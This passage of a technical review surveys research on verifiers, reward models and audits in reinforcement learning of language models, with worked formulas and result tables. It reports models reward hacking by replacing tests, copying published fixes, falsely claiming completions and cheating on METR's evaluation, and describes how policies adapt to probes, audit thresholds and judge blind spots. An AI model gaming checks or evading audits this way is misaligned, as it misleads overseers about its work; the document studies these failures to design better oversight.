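*T* is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same question, and *C* is a constant large enough that failed attacks receive less reward than successful ones. The adversary therefore gets the most reward for answers that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores very low.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. When human annotators compared pairs in which the reward model had scored the adversary's answer higher, they judged that answer worse in 79 to 100% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

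Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two such rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the repaired model stayed ahead of their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In a simulated setting, the best score the policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that its score declined later. The repaired model was frozen while the policy trained.

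The formula also trains the adversary to avoid errors that the two models share. With λ = 10, one of the values Bukharin and colleagues tried, the adversary gets a reward of 22 if R₁ gives a bad answer +2 and R₂ gives it −2, but −18 if both give it +2. When the attacks stopped working after two rounds, this meant only that the adversary could no longer find errors on which the models disagreed. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. As with a held-out judge, people should still check some of the work that both models accept.

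### Program behaviour as the label

For code, the label can come from how the programs behave. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Agentic Verifier to search for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. It receives a contest problem and two candidate solutions, runs code to explore how they behave, and writes a small program that generates a test input. Its reward is 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules.

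In one example, two programs had passed all of a benchmark's tests. The verifier found an input of seven numbers on which one returned 159 and the other 167. The right answer is 159, so the benchmark had accepted a wrong program.

To choose among 64 candidate programs, the system runs them all on the generated inputs and favours those whose outputs agree with the largest group. Ma and colleagues also tested models without the special training in the same role:

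| Model that writes the test inputs | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| none (a candidate picked at random) | 74.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3, 30B, no special training | 78.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3, 235B, no special training | 79.5% | 43.2% |
| Agentic Verifier, 30B | 82.4% | 47.3% |

Training mattered more than size here, unlike in the ProcessBench scores. But the programs were already finished, and no policy was learning to get past the verifier, so the table doesn't show how reliable the verifier would be as a source of reward. The method also depends on the candidates making different mistakes. Two programs with the same bug give the same output, so if most of the 64 candidates share a bug, the vote selects a wrong program.

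The migration doesn't need the vote because the old service, which already supplies the hidden tests, can act as the reference. The verifier would search for sequences of requests that get different replies from the old and new services, and it would need a rule to ignore intended differences, such as new timestamps. With GRPO, the designer should also run every sequence against all the attempts in a group, so that the attempts' scores are comparable.

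### Attacking the criteria before training

Sometimes the judge applies a milestone's wording correctly, but the wording leaves something out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before any policy trains on a rubric. Their system, RubricArmor, uses only prompts, with no retraining. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. GPT-4.1-mini checks that the answer gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms the defect. A repair agent then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the changes. The loop runs for at most seven rounds.

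For the undo guide, the first criterion might be "explains how to restart the old service". An attacker could write a guide that explains this but not how to restore the service's database. The repaired criteria would then require both.

The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rate fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

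The effect of the repairs on trained policies varied. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% when trained with the repaired rubrics and 18.2% with the unrepaired ones. Qwen3-4B gained less, with 42.4% compared with 41.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often the policies exploited the rubrics, so the evidence that repairs prevent exploitation is indirect.

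A single Gemini model serves as the attacker, the quality judge, the repair agent and the reviewer. If that model doesn't recognise that an undo guide must restore the database, the attacker is unlikely to try omitting that step. Even if the attacker omitted it by accident, the quality judge wouldn't confirm the defect, and the rubric wouldn't change. The results levelled off after the first few rounds, but this can happen because the attacker has stopped finding new defects, even though some remain.

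### Does every fixed reward fail in the end?

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) argues that verifiers will always need updating. People can't fully specify what they want from a coding agent, and they often notice an omission only when they see work that exploits it. Every verifier therefore measures a proxy for what they want, and a stronger policy finds more cases where the two differ. The paper concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow".

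Its main evidence comes from agents that fix bugs in real software projects and earn reward when the tests pass. Some agents looked up the published fix instead of working it out. The team added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and penalises such shortcuts. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects recent attempts and adds any new recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. The averages over three benchmarks were:

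| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Choosing by total pass rate alone would have favored the run without the monitor, even though it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut.

The figures are less clear on the general claim that a verifier has to keep changing. The monitor used in training also decided which attempts to flag, so any shortcut it missed counts as honest work. And the team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, whereas testing the claim would require comparing it with one that stayed fixed.

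*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as required. But the theorem holds however capable the policy is, so it gives no reason to expect a fixed verifier to get worse as the policy improves. A proof checker such as Verus avoids this problem by rejecting programs that it can't prove correct. If the specification is right and the checker has no bugs, even a stronger policy can't get a wrong program accepted. The paper's argument is much stronger for milestones like the undo guide, where nobody can list in advance everything that matters.

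### What an update can break

A new verifier can be worse than the old one. The Qwen team revised the instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects. By the fourth revision, the agent picked the best of up to four versions of a project 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% after the first. The fifth revision added more detailed rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%.

A verifier that trains only on the latest mistakes may start accepting old ones again. Bukharin and colleagues keep the bad answers from earlier rounds in the training data to prevent this. RubricArmor's repair agent uses a record of past attacks. A designer should also keep a fixed test set of past mistakes and reject any update that accepts more of them than the previous verifier did.

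A verifier may also reject good work. An adversary produces only bad examples, often strange ones, so the verifier could learn to reject anything unusual. When Bukharin and colleagues used many more than 1,000 adversarial answers, the resulting policies got worse, and they suspect that the reward model had overfitted to a narrow set of attacks. In *Rubric Armor*, repairs based on unconfirmed defects lowered accuracy on one test set from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because the new criteria penalised valid answers. The labelled sample should therefore include good work, especially any that the verifier rejected.

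Updating the verifier also makes the training reward harder to interpret. If the reward falls after an update, the policy may have got worse or the verifier may have got stricter. The held-out judge should stay frozen so that scores from different rounds remain comparable.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

Bukharin and colleagues used 672 GPU-hours for two rounds of attack and repair plus the usual training, three times the 224 hours for the usual training alone. *RL Tango* trains a second model and generates a written verification of every solution. RubricArmor only requires calls to an existing model, once per rubric. But if an agent writes new milestones in every attempt, the repairs would have to be redone each time, which is another reason to share one list of milestones across a group.

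If it is practical to run a trusted check on every attempt, the designer should use that check as the reward. A trained verifier can then add only credit for intermediate steps. If no trusted check exists, the designer has no way to correct the verifier by retraining it. Retraining best justifies the extra resources when the designer can run the check on only a sample of attempts and the policy trains for long enough to exploit a frozen verifier.

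The undo guide is such a case. A run of 300 steps with 256 attempts each produces 76,800 guides. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to test one, testing them all would take 25,600 hours, while testing a sample of 200 would take about 67. A sensible use of the first 200 labels would be to compare several frozen judges and audit their exposure, since a larger judge may solve the problem without any training.

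If the policy still exploits the best judge, 200 labels may be too few to retrain that judge, since Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 examples per round. They would be enough to repair the milestone's criteria as RubricArmor does, with the engineers' tests confirming defects instead of a model. Retraining becomes more attractive when labels are automatic, for example when the old service can answer the same requests as the new one.

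## Auditing completions the agent has graded itself

Engineers would need 25,600 hours to test every undo guide from one training run. A designer who doesn't have those hours, and has no judge good enough to replace the tests, could let the agent report its own completions, reward it for them, and have engineers inspect a sample. The inspections show how often the reports are false. If the designer also penalizes the false reports that inspections catch, false reporting earns the agent less reward on average.

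### What an agent's own report is worth

In a pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, independent researchers Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi measured how far such reports can differ from reality. Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated sign-ups from properties of the site such as page size and the number of steps. In each cycle the agent proposed one change, and an evaluator either kept it or rolled it back.

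The experiment used the same agent and varied only the evaluator. The first evaluator accepted every change the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the changed files and its own earlier verdicts but not the sign-up count. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

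| Evaluator | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 56% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| A judge reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups didn't rise. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer quote, lowered them to 91, and the agent reported those as improvements too. Park and Choi call this a "progress mirage". Nobody was training the agent, so these false claims look like honest mistakes. Rewarding the agent for its claims would add an incentive to make more of them.

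Every unproductive change that the judge accepted reduced sign-ups. The judge gave plausible reasons for accepting them, but nothing in the files showed how the simulated visitors would respond. In a control task, the site had to meet five visible requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted no unproductive changes in that task, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's word were still unproductive. A judge can therefore check that an undo guide has the required sections, but it may not be able to tell whether the instructions work.

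The percentages rest on very few cases. The judge accepted nine changes, four of them harmful. Park and Choi also chose the simulator's weights, which determine how often a plausible change backfires, and they widened their definition of a mirage after registering a draft plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect, a definition under which all three evaluators score 0%. The wider definition is more sensible, since a harmful change is worse than a useless one. Still, the pilot supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

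The measured outcome was also an incomplete test of progress. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose, and the third evaluator's rule counted this as progress. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts.

A designer can't, in general, find false claims from the training logs alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases in which the verifier gives identical verdicts. In one case every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same distribution of responses, rewards and weight updates in both cases, and no program that reads only this record can distinguish them. An inspection can distinguish them because it adds outside information about correctness.

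### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a false claim that nobody catches earns *m*. An auditor inspects each claim with probability *a* and recognises a false one with probability *d*, so the chance of catching a false claim is *ad*. If a caught claim earns −P instead of *m*, a false claim earns on average

(1 − ad)m − adP

This is negative only if

P > m(1 − ad) / (ad)

For a milestone that pays 0.1, the penalty must exceed these values:

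| Share of claims audited | Auditor always recognises a false claim (d = 1) | Recognises half (d = 0.5) | Recognises none (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.9 | no penalty suffices |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | no penalty suffices |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.3 | no penalty suffices |

The last column applies to any kind of false claim that the auditor systematically accepts, even if the auditor is excellent at catching other kinds.

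*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same condition with an extra term for the cost of producing each report. That term seems to have the wrong sign in the printed inequality. The paper's payoff formulas imply that the penalty must increase as the cost of a false report falls relative to that of an honest one.

The condition above compares a false claim with earning nothing. If honest work earns *h* on average, a false claim only has to earn less than *h*, so the required penalty falls to (m(1 − ad) − h) / (ad). An agent that reaches the milestone in half its honest attempts has *h* = 0.05. With 5% audits and perfect detection, the penalty then needs to exceed 0.9 instead of 1.9.

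This helps explain why easier tasks reduce cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the tests. On hard problems, the model ended up exploiting this in all ten runs without safeguards, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. On hard milestones, *h* is close to zero and the designer needs nearly the full penalty.

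#### Honest claims that auditors reject

Auditors also make mistakes about good work. If an auditor wrongly rejects a true claim with probability φ, a true claim loses aφ(m + P) on average. At the break-even penalty, m + P equals m/(ad), so the loss is

φm / d

The audit rate cancels out of the average loss. With φ = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, honest milestones lose a fifth of their reward on average, whether the designer audits 5% of them or 50%. Only a more accurate auditor reduces this loss.

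The audit rate determines how the loss is spread across honest claims. With 5% audits, a few honest claims receive −3.9 each, while with 50% audits, more of them receive −0.3 each. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for people applying to an institution. It assumes that the harm to a wrongly accused person grows faster than the penalty, and concludes that replacing detection with harsher penalties does additional harm. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding harm is a large update against good work.

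### Why GRPO weakens the penalty

The deterrence condition concerns average reward, but GRPO trains on advantages, which it divides by the group's standard deviation. Take four attempts, of which two falsely claim a milestone and two honestly report failure. With *m* = 0.1, 5% audits, perfect detection and P = 1.9, a false claim earns exactly zero on average, the same as an honest failure. The advantage of one of the false claims is as follows:

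| The auditor catches | Probability | Advantage of this claim |
|---|---|---|
| neither false claim | 90.25% | +1.00 |
| only the other one | 4.75% | +0.66 |
| only this one | 4.75% | −1.73 |
| both | 0.25% | −1.00 |

The average advantage is +0.85, so training makes false claims more likely even though they no longer raise the expected reward. A larger penalty barely helps, because no advantage in a group of four can fall below −√3, or about −1.73. In this group, even with an unlimited penalty, the average stays positive until the auditor inspects about 37% of the claims. If the designer subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average advantage at P = 1.9 is zero, as the condition predicts.

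In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that such a limit exists for groups of any size and show its effect in experiments. They also trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a check that took little compute but could be fooled, using the full test suite as the auditor. At the start, 24% of the model's responses were false passes. When they randomly audited a third of the passing responses and penalized those that failed the full suite, 46 to 56% of responses were false passes in the last ten steps, compared with 53% without any audits.

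Withholding the reward from a caught false claim is even weaker. If every claim in a group is false and the auditor catches them all, a reward of zero makes them equal to the honest failures, so all the advantages are zero and training doesn't move the policy away from false claims. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught claim as far below failure as a pass is above it, which is −0.1 for the milestone. In a fully audited group of false claims and honest failures, this exactly reverses the advantages. When they audited at each step the eight groups with the fewest passes, false passes ended at 46% if caught ones got the same reward as failures and at 0.04% with the penalty.

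### Frequent audits or severe penalties

Under the deterrence condition, a designer could halve the number of audits if they roughly doubled the penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of trade-off in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, without dividing advantages by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against an imperfect reward model. Two stronger reward models supplied the score for audited responses, and the policy received a penalty if the original score had been much too high. They kept the audit rate times the size of the penalty equal to 1.

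A separate pair of judges compared the trained policies with the starting model. The policy trained without audits won 66.6% of comparisons. The policy trained with a 2% audit rate and a fine factor of 50 won 67.2%, and the one trained with a 20% rate and a factor of 5 won 71.4%. At the 2% rate, a few fined responses dominated some updates, because the most extreme advantage was −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%.

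Frequent audits also put more of the better reward models' scores into training, which could explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues checked this with 5% audits that corrected the score without a fine. The win rate was 68.0%, so the extra information probably accounts for only some of the difference. For milestones, this is a reason to spend money on more inspections before raising the penalty, whether or not the designer keeps dividing by the standard deviation.

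### How many completions to inspect

If a share *f* of claims is false and the auditor recognises every one, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 2% and *n* = 150, the chance of catching at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%. Testing 150 undo guides at 20 minutes each takes 50 hours. If the auditor recognises only half of the false claims, the chance falls to 78%, and reaching 95% takes 299 audits.

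If the 150 audits find nothing, the designer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of claims are false in ways the auditor can recognise. A sample of 150 is enough to detect a high rate of false claims but too small to track modest changes in the rate. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 audits. If only one claim in 500 is false, the designer needs about 1,500 audits for a 95% chance of seeing a false one.

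These figures assume that the claims are independent. If the agent makes the same false claim on every attempt at a task, 150 guides from ten tasks contain much less information than 150 guides from 150 tasks. The policy also changes during training, so a clean audit at step 50 offers little assurance about step 250.

### Random or targeted sampling

A random sample estimates the false-claim rate for all the agent's work, while a targeted one aims to find more false claims for the same money. The estimate from a targeted sample is misleading unless the designer corrects it. Suppose a simple screening program flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims as suspicious. Engineers inspect 10% of the flagged claims and find 20 false ones, then inspect 1% of the rest and find one. Of the 190 claims they inspected, 11% were false. But each false claim in the first group represents ten, and the one in the second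 represents a hundred, so the estimate for all the work is

(20 / 0.10 + 1 / 0.01) / 10,000 = 3%

This correction works only if every claim has some chance of inspection. With no audits of unflagged claims, the estimate would have been 2%. The single false claim in the second group also makes the 3% very uncertain.

Targeting matters more when audits change the reward. In the programming experiment, Li and colleagues spent the same share of audits on whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest attempts had passed. False passes dropped to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with half as many audits as random selection used. As in the frozen-judge experiments, a pass earns a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group pass, so catching a false pass in such a group removes a larger push towards cheating. Auditing 20% of passes was enough in both runs, but auditing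 10% left more than 40% false passes. A far heavier penalty at 10% suppressed false passes only for a while.

For self-graded milestones, the designer would first audit groups in which few attempts claim the milestone, which requires all attempts to share one list of milestones. The order doesn't depend on how the claims are worded, so the agent can't avoid an audit by rewording them. Groups in which every attempt claims the milestone come last. False claims in these groups gain no advantage, but audits may never correct them, and by the end of a bad run they could make up most of the false claims. When false passes spread in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more false passes than random groups did.

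When audits are targeted by content, the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Wang and colleagues audited responses that the training reward model scored much higher than a second model did. They set the threshold to select 5% of responses, but as the policy changed, the rule selected 8.2%. It produced the best win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, though the gain per audit was about the same as for random selection. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, perhaps because the policy was learning to stay under it, or perhaps by chance. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which auditors check the factors that a model reports as important to its answer, so the model can avoid audits by reporting fewer factors. Similarly, if detailed claims attracted audits, an agent would benefit from making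 vague ones.

### Measuring or changing the reward

If audit results never affect the reward, training doesn't push the policy to get past the auditor, but it keeps rewarding false claims. Penalizing failed audits can correct the policy, but the policy may then learn the auditor's weaknesses.

Wong and colleagues studied this risk with monitors that checked every response, using either a judge or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity). When flagged responses received an ordinary penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. As with frozen judges, accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well the monitors worked. A simulated monitor that was right 70% of the time and made random errors did at least as well as more accurate real monitors.

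Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but were also associated with more adaptation to the probe. Under the heaviest penalty, which varied with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into answers that were almost all wrong. Screening, a milder option, removes flagged responses from training without penalising them. It prevented the model's internal activity from shifting to get past the probe, although some runs still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

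In two other settings, Wong and colleagues improved the design by combining easier tasks, a more sensitive threshold and a more capable judge. In a medical chat task, this cut the rate at which the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and its answers were no less accurate. With biographies, it cut the rate of responses padded with invented facts by 86 points, while the same approach with a probe cut that rate by only 9.

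A designer can use both kinds of audit if each has its own sample. One random sample should stay out of the reward for the whole run, and people or trusted tests should inspect it. Another model is a weaker choice of inspector, because three judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training also became much less accurate on the trained policy's work.

Measuring the undo guides with 150 tests every 50 steps takes 300 hours over a 300-step run. Correcting the policy by auditing 20% of the guides takes up to 5,120 hours, or about 17 hours of one engineer's time per training step, and the results must arrive before each update. For a check this slow, it would be better to use audits for measurement, stop training when the false-claim rate rises, and return to an earlier version of the policy. Audits that change the reward are better suited to checks that take seconds but are too expensive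 to run every time.

### How to score the false completions

Once auditors find false completions, someone has to decide how to count them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

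| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its work were the same in every row. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Part of the instability comes from the test itself, because only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR was judging attempts to exploit the tests rather than the model's reports about itself, but false milestone claims would distort a completion rate in the same way.

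Discarding the doubtful attempts can bias the results. It left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the same would happen with milestones. Suppose the agent attempts 60 easy milestones and completes 54, then attempts 40 hard ones, completes 4 and falsely claims another 30. Counting the false claims as successes gives a completion rate of 88%, counting them as failures gives 58%, and discarding them gives 83%. On the hard milestones alone, discarding them raises the rate from 10% to 40%, because it removes 30 of the 40 attempts.

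## Measuring whether separated roles share errors

The audit calculations all depend on how often the auditor recognises a false claim. If the auditor is a language model, it may do worst on the mistakes that the policy overlooks. The two models may share weights or training data, or they may fail to detect the same errors for some other reason.

### The miss rate on the policy's own errors

The number to measure is the verifier's miss rate, the share of the policy's wrong claims that the verifier accepts. This is a false-positive rate for one particular model's errors. If a share *w* of all claims is wrong and the miss rate is *b*, the verifier falsely accepts *w* × *b* of all claims.

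Average accuracy can hide large differences in this number. Suppose 30% of the migration agent's claims are wrong, and the designer can choose between two verifiers:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims accepted (miss rate) | 10% | 60% |
| Right claims rejected | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 82% |
| False acceptances, as a share of all claims | 3% | 18% |
| Wrong claims among those accepted | 5% | 20% |

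The two are almost equally accurate, but B rewards six times as many false claims.

An early experiment had the same problem. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a language model checked block-stacking plans that the same model had written. It judged 61 of 100 plans correctly, compared with the 55 it would have got right by accepting every plan. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a miss rate of 84%.

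### The same weights in both roles

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges miss more of their own errors than of other models' errors. The task is close to milestone checking, because the judge gives a yes or no on one criterion at a time. For programming problems, each criterion was whether a program would pass a hidden unit test, and running the test gave the correct answer. They divided each judge's miss rate on its own failures by its average miss rate on unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

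GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, the highest accuracy of the twelve judges, but its ratio was 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for the largest Gemma model. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text contains commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

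A ratio of 20 could mean 20% compared with 1%, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 misses most of its own errors. It also compares different failures, since each model fails different tests. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but GPT-5's ratio may still be higher partly because its failures are harder to spot. The bias can also arise without favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem when writing the program may misread it the same way when judging.

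*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models verify their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families, across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems tended to accept more of the wrong answers written by themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. The study measures a verifier's usefulness by its gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, A's gain is about 25 points and B's about 10. Gains were largest when the verifier came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers.

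Lu and colleagues suggest that many newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A Qwen3 model has usually checked its answer once already and missed any errors that remain, so having it check again may add little.

#### A policy judged by its own starting weights

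There is good evidence that a verifier can provide a useful reward even when it starts from the same weights as the policy. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained each policy with rewards from a frozen copy of its starting weights. The copy checks whether an answer meets each item in a rubric, and the method divides the reward among the words of the answer according to how much each contributed to the verdict.

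When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained with itself as judge, its score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, rose from 32.2 to 44.5. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the training judge instead, the score rose to 45.9. On all four datasets, the self-judged policy finished within two points of the best result from any larger judge. The main test grader was the same 30-billion-parameter model, which if anything favours the policy trained against it. When a Mistral model graded the self-judged policy, the score rose from 28.1 to 36.4.

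GRPO may explain why self-preference did so little damage here. All attempts in a group come from one policy, so leniency that raises every score equally cancels out. The datasets also supplied the rubrics, so the policy couldn't choose criteria that its copy judges badly. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure miss rates, so their results can't rule out a blind spot that the policy would find in a longer run.

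#### What the question and the evidence contribute

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how one set of weights can do badly in one role and well in another. The paper studies decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of text. When one of these models, JEV, chose the actions, it completed only 42.9% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, and 14.7% of the tasks where one step has to come before another. For example, when asked to put a heated mug on a table, such a model often puts it there without heating it first.

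JEV could identify the missing step, but the easier half of the goal led it to underrate that step. When it was at the table with a cold mug, or in a similar situation, it gave the required step a probability of 14.6%. When the researchers shortened the goal to heating the mug, that probability rose to 77.6%.

A judge has an advantage over an actor because it can read what happened next. For actions taken in these situations, JEV's average score for whether the action had helped was 0.41 when it saw the record up to that point and 0.59 when it saw the whole attempt. All of these attempts succeeded, so part of the increase could be due to JEV seeing the successful outcome.

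The wording of the question affects JEV's scores. Liu and colleagues gave JEV 462 complete attempts and asked about each action in two ways. When they asked whether the task would succeed after the action, actions that completed a milestone scored 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the action had helped to achieve the goal, the gap was 0.36. The first question has the same answer for every action in an attempt, so the answer can't distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

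They then added JEV's scores to the ordinary outcome reward while training a small Qwen policy on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Question JEV answered about each action | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| none (outcome reward only) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In both of the lower rows, JEV's input was the whole attempt. When its input was only the record up to each action, the two questions gave similar results, so the better question helped only when the input was the whole attempt.

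JEV used the same weights as actor and as judge, but the trained policy was a different model. The experiment therefore shows that a weak actor can be a useful judge, but not how well a judge detects errors made by a policy that shares its weights. The Guide, which screened theorems for a proposer with the same base model, was also useful as a separate role with its own instructions.

For the migration, the full log should therefore come with a question about a specific event, such as whether the new service answered a login request. Such a question can't help when the log lacks the deciding fact, as with the judge that read a website's files but couldn't see its sign-ups. It also can't correct a misunderstanding that the model has in both roles, which was a weakness of RubricArmor too.

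### Different developers, similar mistakes

Models from different developers also share mistakes, perhaps because their training data overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

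A shared developer or architecture explains only some of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the 29-point difference from chance. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

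Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects judging. They measure similarity as

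κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Take a simplified version that counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The full measure also considers which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

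Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The largest Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers.

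Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that their similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, but neither their study nor Kim and colleagues' isolates it by varying the data while holding everything else fixed. Hard questions and similar training methods could also produce some of the same pattern.

### How much several judges add

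Suppose a milestone earns reward only if two judges both accept it. If each misses a share *p* of wrong claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss the same wrong claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1, the probability that both judges accept a wrong claim is 1% if their errors are independent and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. If 30% of the migration agent's claims are wrong, one judge falsely accepts 3% of all claims. Requiring both judges to accept reduces this to 0.3% if their errors are independent and 1.65% if the correlation is 0.5.

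The second judge still cuts false acceptances almost by half, but adding it also means that more correct claims are rejected. If each judge rejects 10% of correct claims, 19% are rejected by at least one judge when the judges' errors are independent, or 14.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

For larger panels, researchers often use the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

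At a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as about 1.7 (5/3) independent ones, and no number of judges can count as more than 2. The formula gives the precision of the panel's average verdict, not the accuracy of a majority vote.

Three studies from 2026 applied it to language-model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked judges how one sentence relates logically to another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better.

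| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
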